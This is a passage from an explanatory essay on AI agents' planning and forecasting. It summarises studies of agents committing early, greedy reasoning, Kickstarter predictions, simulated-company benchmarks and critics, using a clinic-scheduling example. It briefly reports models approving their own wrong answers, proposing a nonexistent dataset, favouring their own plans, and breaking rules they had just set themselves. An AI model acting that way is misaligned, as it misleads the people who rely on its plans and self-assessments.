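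Manchuliantsau also tested whether dividing each plan into typed stages improved the ranking. A typed stage specifies, among other things, who acts, what evidence exists and what would count as success. He registered this test in advance and promised to report a tie or a loss. The staged version's AUC was 0.144 lower than that of RouteCast's overall score (interval −0.471 to 0.176) and 0.089 lower than that of the simple rule (interval −0.412 to 0.278). Both intervals include zero, so the pilot gives no evidence that the stages helped.

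This was a rather weak test of the idea, because the model had to invent the stages from one-sentence descriptions. It labelled the first stage as already observed in 58% of the plans, which suggests that it sometimes took a product description as evidence of customers. The staged ranking also depended more on the estimated market size than on the stage probabilities. Multiplying those probabilities gave an AUC of only 0.333, partly because ambitious plans have more stages and each extra stage lowers the result.

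This is a small pilot by one independent researcher, who is developing a commercial version. He had not kept these companies fully separate from earlier work on the system. Manchuliantsau does not claim that RouteCast's probabilities are accurate or that using it improves decisions. He next plans to register forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes and check them after set periods, such as 30, 90 and 180 days. The clinics could do this without RouteCast by writing down today how many evening appointments they expect to fill in the first month.

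### Research ideas before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) avoided backtesting in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* by having people carry out the plans. The plans were research ideas about new ways of prompting language models, taken from an earlier study in which experts had scored the written proposals. Some ideas came from human experts and others from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

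The researchers randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 experienced participants. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 received an AI idea. The participants had three months and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

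| Score | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone carried them out, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After people carried them out, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four. Their final scores were lower than those of the human ideas, but the difference was not statistically significant when each idea was counted once.

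In this study, ideas that scored higher before the work was done hardly scored higher afterward. The correlation between the overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, where 1 means the two scores rise together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. The samples were too small to rule out a modest relationship, and disagreement among reviewers would make any relationship look weaker. Still, a manager who picked the highest-scoring proposal would have had little reason to expect the best result.

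Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", and added that the outcome was hard to predict. A score given on that assumption mostly measures how good the result would be if the uncertain part went well. Someone reviewing the clinics' plan could easily do the same, judging the rota on the assumption that patients will use the evening sessions.

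Carrying out the ideas revealed practical problems too. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. Another impressed a reviewer because it called for ratings from native speakers, but the participant who carried it out used a model's ratings instead. In total, participants made this change to six AI ideas, generally to save time and money, though excluding all six did not change the findings. Some ideas also named outdated models, which participants replaced with newer ones.

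The later scores are still opinions, even though the reviewers had seen results. Prompting experiments are also much easier to run than a group of clinics. A newer model might propose ideas that hold up better when tested than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did, but those ideas would not necessarily be easier to judge before testing, since the experts' scores were almost as uninformative for ideas written by other experts.

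## Why do AI agents stay with their first plan?

A reviewer who can't predict how a plan will turn out can still ask for a different one, and the clinics lose almost nothing by switching plans on the first day. An AI agent is a model that works on a task by using tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. It can drop an approach at any moment and lose even less, only some computing time. But in several recent studies, agents settled on an approach early and spent most of their time refining it.

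*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this. Its research questions came from two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. This meant the agents couldn't look up the answers, and people who had spent months on each question could grade the results.

One question was whether researchers can break a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, into separate traits and control those traits by changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when predictions on new data become much less accurate, before anyone knows the correct answers.

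Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold (software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working). Each had five days, later extended to six, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for renting processors, and full web access. The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with their rented machines, and ran hundreds of experiments with very little human help. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1.

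### Exploration that ended early

In pilot runs, agents settled on an approach too quickly. Kirgis and colleagues therefore told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent (another instance of the model with its own task) judged that they had explored enough. The personas agent planned to explore for about 42 hours and test three methods. It got some basic positive results from the first method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

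The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 100-plus hours on a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal for an alarm. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

Both agents began with their most ambitious idea and gave it up within ten hours, after tests too small to show much either way. They then spent days on a weaker approach that they never fundamentally changed. The clinics' assistant would behave similarly if it dismissed the booking system after a quick search and then spent a week perfecting the evening rota.

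The personas agent did try a new method during the extra day, but the nine-hour test failed. By then, the agent had used most of its time.

### Faults found, approach kept

In the experiments on puzzles and medical images, models often approved their own wrong answers. The subagent that reviewed the research agents' drafts was much more critical. It saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision.

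The agent's final reviews raised some of the same complaints as the human experts. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five main traits, and the agent had said the same in its final review. Nguyen's main criticism of the TabPFN paper was that failing with six hand-designed measures did not prove that nothing else would work, and the final review of that paper also made this point.

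The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa noticed that whenever the agent gave up a hypothesis, it moved to a more limited and less interesting one. This was partly because the reviews listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents also gave too much weight to their most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

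Suppose the clinics' assistant reviews its plan and notes that nobody has checked why patients wait. If it behaves like these agents, it will add a sentence acknowledging this to its next draft but keep the same evening rota.

The rejections don't show that the model judged research well. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The subagent was also too generous, mostly giving a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts firmly rejected.

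Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why they stuck with their approaches. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after receiving another rejection.

### What two cases can show

Two papers are a very small sample, and both graders knew that an AI had written the paper they were reading. They had also answered the same question in their own way, which may have made them less sympathetic to a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

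The scaffold may have contributed to the failures. A bug in OpenClaw forced the researchers to reset the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, because the two papers were similarly poor despite the different numbers of resets, but two runs are weak evidence. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative conclusion.

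To test whether the scaffold was to blame, the researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, both made by OpenAI. This agent also made no novel contribution and ran experiments that were too small. But it spent most of its time trying different hypotheses, and began testing one on a larger scale only after using most of its budget. It ran out of money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Early commitment therefore can't fully explain the poor papers, because an agent can also fail by exploring for too long.

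The study's co-authors disagree about what went wrong in the main runs. The paper describes it as a lack of creative problem solving. Some co-authors prefer "epistemic lock-in", which *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes as an inability to use feedback productively. The agents' opening ideas resembled the experts' own early ideas, which suggests that the model could think of reasonable approaches before committing to one. But repairing a failed idea may take more creativity than proposing the obvious ones.

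An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving a fresh copy of the model the question and the failed results, but not the draft. If the copy found a better approach, lock-in would be the more likely cause. The agents could have tried this with their own subagents, but they rarely used subagents to start again.

### Choosing one step at a time

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, offer a more general explanation for early mistakes that agents don't correct. They treat step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, a rule that always takes the action that looks best at the moment:

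chosen action = the a that maximises u(s, a)

where s is the current situation, a is a possible action, and u is a score for how good that action looks now. The score need not reflect what happens later.

Suppose longer hours score 7 for the clinics today and the best step after that adds 1, while the booking system scores 4 and the best step after it adds 8. A greedy planner chooses longer hours and ends with 8, while a planner that looks one step further chooses the booking system and ends with 12.

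Wang and colleagues prove that the loss from greedy choice can be arbitrarily large. Beam search, which keeps several partial plans at once, doesn't remove the problem, because the best plan may score too low at the first step to be kept. These worst-case results show that such situations can exist, but not how often planners encounter them.

The researchers then tested different ways of choosing on questions that a model answers by following links through a database of facts. Each question came with part of the database, guaranteed to contain a path to the answer. They also identified "traps", first moves that scored well immediately but led somewhere worse.

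| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The first move strongly affected the outcome. The methods the researchers compared performed equally well when forced to start with a correct move, and all of them failed when forced to start with a trap.

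In FLARE, the researchers' own method, the model proposes several actions and simulates where each would lead, normally three steps ahead. It compares the resulting paths to score the first action on each. It takes only one action before planning again, so that later information can still change its course. On one set of questions, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8% with greedy choice to 71.8%.

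FLARE also helped in ALFWorld, a simulated environment where an agent completes tasks through a series of tool calls. It raised a standard agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning, in which successful behaviour earns a reward, reached 77.4% without FLARE's search, so a similar improvement is possible without explicit lookahead.

The database experiment shows that greedy choice works badly, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary reasoning is greedy. The greedy method scored one link at a time, whereas a model that writes freely can discuss the consequences of an action before choosing it. Anthropic's study of rhyming verse also found that a model planned ahead within a line.

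Lookahead also depends on how well the model can simulate the future. The links in the database were known, but the clinics' assistant would have to predict how patients respond to longer hours. If it is working from the mistaken premise that the clinics have too few appointments, it will probably predict shorter waits every time.

### Measuring when a model has settled

An agent that settles on an answer early may still be right. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) therefore uses the term "premature commitment" only for settling on one interpretation or plan so early that it prevents useful revision.

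They looked for signs of settling in a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, answered 100 questions by searching for evidence, with ten runs per question. Mehta and Datta recorded the hidden state at the fourth step of each run and calculated

similarity = the average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states in two runs. The cosine, written cos, is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. High similarity suggests that separate runs have arrived at much the same place.

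When similarity was higher, the runs varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). The pattern also appeared in two other models and with a second set of questions. But much of it arose because runs that had found similar evidence also tended to behave alike. The association disappeared once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text of that evidence, and it was also absent among the harder questions.

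Similarity also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 for the 62 questions that the model usually got right and 0.932 for 21 questions that it usually got wrong while mostly repeating the same answer, a difference that could be due to chance.

Mehta and Datta then added an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy. The length of the runs varied 28% less than with an equally long neutral instruction. It varied only 15% less than with no added instruction, and that difference may have been due to chance. Accuracy was 90.8% with the commitment instruction, 90.2% with the neutral one and 92.3% with neither, so reducing the variation did not improve accuracy.

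Mehta and Datta acknowledge that the experiments never showed an agent ignoring evidence that would have corrected it. The experiments measured settling, but we don't know whether the agents settled too early. Similarly, if the managers asked their assistant ten times and it recommended longer hours every time, they would learn only that its answer was stable, since every request would name the same two options.

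### A choice before the text states one

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how a preference forms within a single decision. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, had to move through a grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers cut this reasoning off at many points and made the model choose a direction immediately. They defined commitment as the point after which this forced choice no longer changed.

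The preference typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, after an average of six changes. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also locate an explicit commitment to a move in the text. The preference had settled before that commitment in all but one of them, by a median of 523 tokens.

The clinics' assistant might likewise settle on a preference before writing a careful comparison of longer hours and a new booking system. This is only a possibility, since choosing moves on a grid is much simpler than planning for several clinics, but the managers could not rule it out by reading the comparison. Settling halfway through the reasoning isn't necessarily too early, since half the reasoning may be enough to choose a move.

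When the model changed its preferred move, it had rarely corrected a mistake about its situation. The researchers checked its answers to questions about its current situation at 682 such points, and in only 14 cases had any answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

A settled preference could still change when the researchers inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. While the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, it switched to the suggested move every time. Even at 95% or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. The inserted sentence gave no evidence, so the switches show only that the model was open to suggestion. If a manager objects to the assistant's plan, the assistant may therefore switch to one that is no better.

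### Tasks where persistence pays

In some settings, an agent's first idea matters less than what it does next. In *AutoLab*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 36 research and engineering tasks, such as making a program faster or training a small model. Each task starts with a working but deliberately inefficient solution, and the agent has two to 12 hours to improve it.

An agent's final score was more closely related to how persistently it tested, edited and used the results than to how good its first attempt was. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68 out of 1, and the next-best model scored 0.50. Many other agents either stopped after little exploration or used up their time without producing much.

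The link between persistence and success is a correlation, and a more capable model may be both more persistent and more successful. Persistence is also different from a willingness to change plans. The agents in the Kirgis study revised their papers for days without rethinking them. In AutoLab, an agent can run a test script and soon see whether a change helped. The research agents had only reviews to judge their work by, and the clinics will wait nine months for their result.

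Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven models on the same 36 tasks, three times each, and examined how their solutions developed. They calculated three scores from the test results recorded during each run:

- Solution framing measures how quickly the agent's chosen directions lead to a strong solution.
- Execution measures whether its changes run and give correct results.
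- Feedback control measures whether it keeps its gains and recovers when a change makes things worse.

Every model scored high on execution, from 0.880 to 0.967, while framing scores ranged from 0.473 to 0.612. The two scores use different scales, so the lower framing scores don't prove that framing is harder. But the models differed more in the directions they chose than in how well they carried them out.

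Li and colleagues also found that experience from earlier attempts usually improved an agent's next solution on the same task. But it sometimes hindered the agent, by passing on a mistaken conclusion or keeping it at a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve, though a different approach might. So agents can get stuck even when they have a reliable score.

The researchers examined the best of each model's three solutions to each task and judged only three of these 252 to be novel approaches. The rest mainly adapted or combined known techniques. This somewhat supports the view that agents lack creativity, but the tasks rewarded performance, so agents had no particular reason to try something new.

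### When an early choice is efficient

A quick choice can work reasonably well. One of the seven models made most of its progress early and achieved only 16.5% of the improvement still available later, but its best score in each run averaged 0.667, the fourth highest. The leading model averaged 0.757 and achieved 53.0% of the later improvement.

How much time an agent has also matters. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) compares three systems, AiScientist, AIDE and Codex, on machine-learning tasks. AIDE and Codex improved quickly at first and then largely levelled off. AiScientist started more slowly, probably because it spent more time understanding the task and planning, but kept improving after the others had slowed. Someone who needed a result within a few hours might have done better with AIDE or Codex.

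Committing early makes most sense when mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo, or when further exploration is unlikely to be worth the resources it would use. For example, an agent that is speeding up a program can try an idea, measure the result and restore the old version if necessary. In its attempt at the TabPFN project, GPT-5.6 Sol explored for too long and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing the paper.

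The clinics, by contrast, may not discover a mistake in their plan for months, and by then they will have hired people and changed contracts. Spending another week on alternatives would delay any improvement for patients by a week, but following the wrong plan for nine months would be much worse. Giving the assistant more time may not be enough, though. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had days left and were told to keep exploring, but they still stopped early.

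## How well can models predict which plans will succeed?

An agent that could tell which of several plans was most likely to work would have good reason to drop a weak one. In the forecasts described so far, experts' scores for written research ideas barely predicted the quality of the finished work, and RouteCast's success at ranking start-ups could have been luck. But some models predict well when they compare other people's projects and the results arrive within weeks.

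### The Kickstarter tournament

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper from February, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked 19 models to predict which projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where members of the public help pay for new products. In the autumn of 2025, the researchers chose 30 American technology projects that had launched after every model's training cutoff and were still raising money. They published the predictions before anyone knew the results, which avoids the leakage that affects tests on past cases.

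Each model read summaries of about 500 words that left out names and the amounts raised so far. It compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, with the order swapped the second time, for a total of 870 comparisons. Each time, it wrote a short analysis and picked the project it expected to raise more. The number of wins determined each project's rank.

The researchers also recruited 346 managers, who judged three pairs each and together covered the same 870 comparisons. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera, using summaries on paper and no technology.

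To score a ranking, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of projects and d is the gap between a project's predicted rank and its actual rank. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. Suppose a forecaster ranks five projects but swaps the top two and also the bottom two. Four projects are then one place out, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Because the formula squares the gaps, one large mistake costs more than several small ones.

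The last column of the table shows how much money the five projects each forecaster ranked highest raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
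| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

(The draft's introduction puts the best investor at roughly 60% of pairs, but the detailed results give 67%.)

The managers ranked the full set of projects poorly, but their top picks captured a very large share of the available money. Both results were possible because two projects raised over $400,000 each while many raised almost nothing. Anyone who put those two in their top five captured at least 78% of the available money. An investor may care only about that share.

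### How large is the models' lead?

The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Gemini's lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and three investors are far too few to represent investors in general. Each manager saw only six projects, and the managers' score comes from a combined ranking, so it doesn't measure how well one manager would have ranked all 30.

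Picking the best of 19 models after seeing the results tends to overstate its ability. But Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 later projects, this time without human forecasters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still reached 0.63. GPT-5, set to reason at length, reached 0.69. Many of the later projects raised similar small sums, which made them harder to rank. Combining forecasts from several models or people rarely improved on the best model.

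Scores varied widely across the 19 models. The GPT-5 models, apart from the smallest, scored between 0.67 and 0.71, while the two Claude models ranked near the bottom despite doing well on most standard tests. A manager therefore can't assume that a generally capable assistant will also forecast well.

The task may also have been easier than it sounds. The researchers list each project's category and takings, so a much cruder forecaster can be tested on the same data. Seventeen of the 30 projects were apps, software or websites, and none of them raised more than $15,600. Eight of the other 13, which were mostly physical products, raised more than that. In the 221 pairs with one project from each group, a rule that always picks the non-software project would have been right 192 times. With coin flips for the remaining pairs, it would average about 69% overall, roughly the same as the best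 investor. The rule is easy to think of after seeing the results, but it also gets 140 of 168 such pairs right in the later sample.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than this rule, so its predictions must reflect something beyond it. Still, a good part of the models' success could come from information about what Kickstarter backers usually buy.

### From fundraising to plans

The tournament measured how much money a project raised over a few weeks. It did not measure whether the product worked, arrived on time or supported a business five years later, and a project can raise $400,000 without ever delivering anything.

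Kickstarter also suits a forecaster who works from a written description, because backers decide largely by reading one. But the clinics' waiting times depend on what happens in the clinics, and the plan may not mention the cancelled appointments that go unfilled. The research ideas in Si and colleagues' study are closer to the clinic plan, since their success also depended on what happened when people carried them out.

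The models judged other people's projects, so the tournament did not test self-verification. Self-preference bias could make a model's forecast for its own plan too hopeful. The clinics' managers could reduce this bias by giving both options to a different model without saying which one the assistant recommended.

That model would only be choosing between the two options. A plan can rank above another without being good enough. For example, several of the 30 projects raised less than $1,000 but were still sure to rank above others.

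### Choosing the next research step

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a test closer to planning. The company searched records of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when a researcher took a direction that led the session off course for a while. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

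Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so, as it acknowledges, these figures do not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than its researchers. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that figure applied to Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer its suggestions more than half the time overall only if over two thirds of a researcher's decisions left such room for improvement. This calculation may still understate the model's judgment, because a suggestion just as good as a strong move wouldn't count as better.

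The judge may also have been biased. It had information that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody had carried out the model's step, which might have led to a worse one. That information could have skewed its assessment, as knowing the outcome skewed the students' judgements in Baron and Hershey's experiment. The judge was also a Claude model assessing other Claude models, so it may have favoured suggestions that resembled its own.

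The comparison between Claude models is more convincing because the same judge evaluated them all on the same moments. It suggests that newer models propose better next steps, at least when the person working with them has gone wrong.

### Running a simulated company

A good forecast is of little use to an agent that doesn't act on it, so several research groups have put models in charge of simulated companies, where a program calculates the results of each decision.

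In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had 16 models each run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Each model started with $1 million and no customers. The models set prices, bought advertising, paid for research and negotiated with large customers. The simulator hid how satisfied customers were and what they would pay, so the models had to infer both from sales records, cancellations and social media posts. Spending reduced cash immediately, but its benefits often took weeks to appear, and a model that ran out of cash went bankrupt.

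Each model had three runs. The table shows some of the results.

| | Final cash in best run | Runs ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07 million | 1 of 3 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | $15.8 million | not reported |

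Only the top three models ever finished with more than they started with, and each of them also went bankrupt at least once. None beat the fixed rules, which kept prices constant, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues chose the settings for these rules by trying different combinations, while a model had to manage each run without knowing how the other runs had gone. The result shows that a simple strategy could earn more than any model did, but not that a human manager would have found it on the first attempt.

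Every simulated week, the researchers asked each model to forecast how much cash the company would have four weeks later. In the early weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three of the weakest models. They also wrote more plans for what to do if conditions changed. Opus 4.7, by contrast, soon settled on spending less and waiting, much as the research agents settled on a weak approach and stayed with it.

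These results include models available in mid-2026 and could soon be out of date. The best run rose from about $71,000 with Opus 4.7 to $2.4 million with Opus 4.8, so a later model may well beat the fixed rules. Results also varied with the scaffold, as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Claude Code and Codex, their developers' own coding tools, than in the researchers' simpler scaffold.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

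*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a simulated company with $200,000, eight employees and a year to run it. The models chose contracts and assigned staff to them. About a third of the clients were traps that offered attractive fees, but once a model accepted a job, the work at least tripled and the deadline became almost impossible to meet. A model could identify these clients only from its own failures, and it could see only its last 20 turns and what it had written in a notebook.

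Averaged over three runs, five models made a profit and three finished with more than $1 million. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with $1.27 million. The top three models recorded which clients to avoid and accepted far fewer jobs from them. In two thirds of all runs, the model had no such list in its notebook.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out a correct formula for whether the staff could finish a job on time and wrote itself a rule to take one job at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four jobs without inspecting them, and it averaged about seven at once over the whole run. He et al. describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution. Their instructions to the model recommended running several jobs at once when possible, which may have contributed. But Grok 4.20 also noted that it had a month's money left and then took a job from a client whose earlier jobs had all failed.

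The clinics' assistant could make the same kind of mistake if the managers let it run the plan. It might write a rule on the first day to stop any evening session less than half full, then keep scheduling empty sessions in the third month. A reviewer who read only the plan would approve the rule and miss the later mistake.

The YC-Bench results date from April 2026, but a simulation published that August suggests that newer models still have trouble. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each ran an import and export business ten times, starting with $80,000 each time. They lost money in 51% of the runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average, $188,488, while a strategy written by experts using only information the models could also see reached $436,195.

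### What a simulator can show

Pan and colleagues built a simulator that lets a researcher save the whole business at any point, change one decision and run it forward again. This avoids the selective labels problem, which the clinics can't do because they can't go back to the first day and try the other option. A simulator also runs through months of business in hours, so a model can face the same delayed results many times.

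However, these results are only as realistic as the simulator's rules. Pan and colleagues took products and prices from real listings, and they checked that sensible behaviour earned more than neglect or obvious shortcuts. For example, setting prices to cover all costs earned about $50,000 more than an extreme markup. This check makes it less likely that a high score comes from exploiting a loophole, but it doesn't show that real customers would respond as the simulated ones did.

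The rankings also change from one simulator to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in Business Arena but went bankrupt in two of its three YC-Bench runs. The contrast may partly reflect chance, since three runs are very few, and the simulations also used different scaffolds and tested different skills. But if success in one simulated company doesn't carry over to another, it is weak evidence of how a model would do in a real one.

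A simulation of the clinics would have the same weakness as the assistant's own lookahead, because whoever wrote it would first have to assume a cause for the waits.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

The managers can already test whether the assistant's forecasts are consistent with one another. In a consistency check, they ask the model several related questions and look for answers that cannot all be true. They can do this before any outcome is known, because they check the answers against the rules of logic and probability.

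Suppose the managers ask about the longer hours in three separate conversations. The assistant puts the chance that waits will fall by a quarter at 70%. It gives a 50% chance that the clinics will find enough staff for the evenings. If they don't, it says, the chance that waits will fall by a quarter is only 10%. Each answer sounds reasonable alone. But the three are linked by the formula

P(fall) = P(staffed) × P(fall | staffed) + P(not staffed) × P(fall | not staffed)

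where the vertical bar means "given that". Even if waits were certain to fall once the clinics had enough staff, the total would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%. The assistant said 70%, so at least one of its answers must be wrong.

Other checks are simpler. For example, the chance that waits will fall by at least half can't be higher than the chance that they will fall by at least a quarter. The Kickstarter tournament also tested for consistency. The researchers swapped the order of two projects, and a model that changed its choice had contradicted itself.

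A contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, and asking the assistant to resolve it may not help. The assistant could make the numbers agree by raising its staffing estimate from 50% to 67% and treating success with enough staff as certain, but nobody would have learned anything about the staff. The managers would do better to ask the nurses whether they would work evenings.

Forecasts that pass every check can still be badly wrong. Suppose the assistant revises its answers to an 80% chance of success with enough staff, 10% without, and 45% overall. These forecasts fit together, but if the clinics are losing time to unfilled cancellations, the chance might be 10% with or without the extra staff. A mistaken belief about why patients wait would distort all the forecasts in the same direction, so they could be consistent and still far too high. Similarly, a forecaster who always picked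 the Kickstarter project with the longer summary would almost never contradict themselves, however little they knew about the projects.

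## What does an adversarial critic find, and what does it miss?

Consistent forecasts can all depend on the same mistaken belief, so the managers need a way to challenge that belief. They could appoint a model or person as a critic, whose job is to find faults in a plan. The assistant could simply answer yes when the manager typed "Are you sure?", but a critic has to raise objections.

### Three ways to attack the clinics' plan

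The simplest arrangement has one planner and one critic. The critic reads the plan and lists its faults, with a reason for each. The planner then changes the plan or defends it. The critic can be another model, the same model with new instructions, or a person playing devil's advocate, who argues against the plan whatever they really think of it. A critic of the clinics' plan might ask what happens if two of the six nurses change their minds, or whether the budget covers security in winter. A good critic would also ask what evidence there is that patients wait because the clinics close too early.

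Debate adds an opponent and a judge. One debater argues for longer hours and the other for the booking system, each answering the other's last argument, and then the judge, who can be a manager or another model, picks a winner. The debater for the booking system would probably ask how many appointments already go unused, because a high number would help its case. Its opponent might ask how a booking system would help patients who can't leave work during the day. In dialectical inquiry, a similar but older technique for human groups, the critic offers a rival position as well as arguing against the original one (Spirituality & Health, *how to make the best decisions*, 2018).

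A premortem is an exercise in which reviewers assume the plan has failed and explain why. In *The premortem*, Collins summarises the steps that the psychologist Gary Klein set out in 2007. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone, each member writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. The manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

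In a premortem, the clinics' managers would imagine that nine months have passed and patients are still waiting as long as ever, then ask why. Somebody might answer that the doctors who worked evenings took mornings off, so the number of appointments hardly changed, and a receptionist might mention the cancellations. Starting from the failed result instead of the text of the plan makes it easier to name a cause that the plan never mentions.

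### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Researchers have studied critics in human groups for decades. In a 1990 meta-analysis of earlier studies, Charles Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people without one, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did better than groups that relied on expert advice with no built-in conflict.

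Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry on a complex, unstructured planning task, fairly similar to the clinics' situation. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to write their plans. There were only 25 groups, but if the finding holds, the clinics should prefer the devil's advocate, because their plan depends on one bad assumption and a slower meeting would do little harm.

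A person who sincerely disagrees may be even more useful than a devil's advocate. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one agreed with the assigned position, knew that another disagreed with it, and didn't know the third's real opinion. People who heard a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than people who heard any of the three advocates. An earlier study had found that people who heard a devil's advocate mainly thought of more support for what they already believed, which may explain the difference. These results are consistent with Schwenk's, because he compared having a devil's advocate with having none.

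*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, argues that a sincere opponent stimulates other people's thinking, whereas nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. It also describes experiments in which one challenger made it easier for others to resist a majority, even when the challenger was wrong. So in a human group, part of a critic's value comes from what the other members then think and say.

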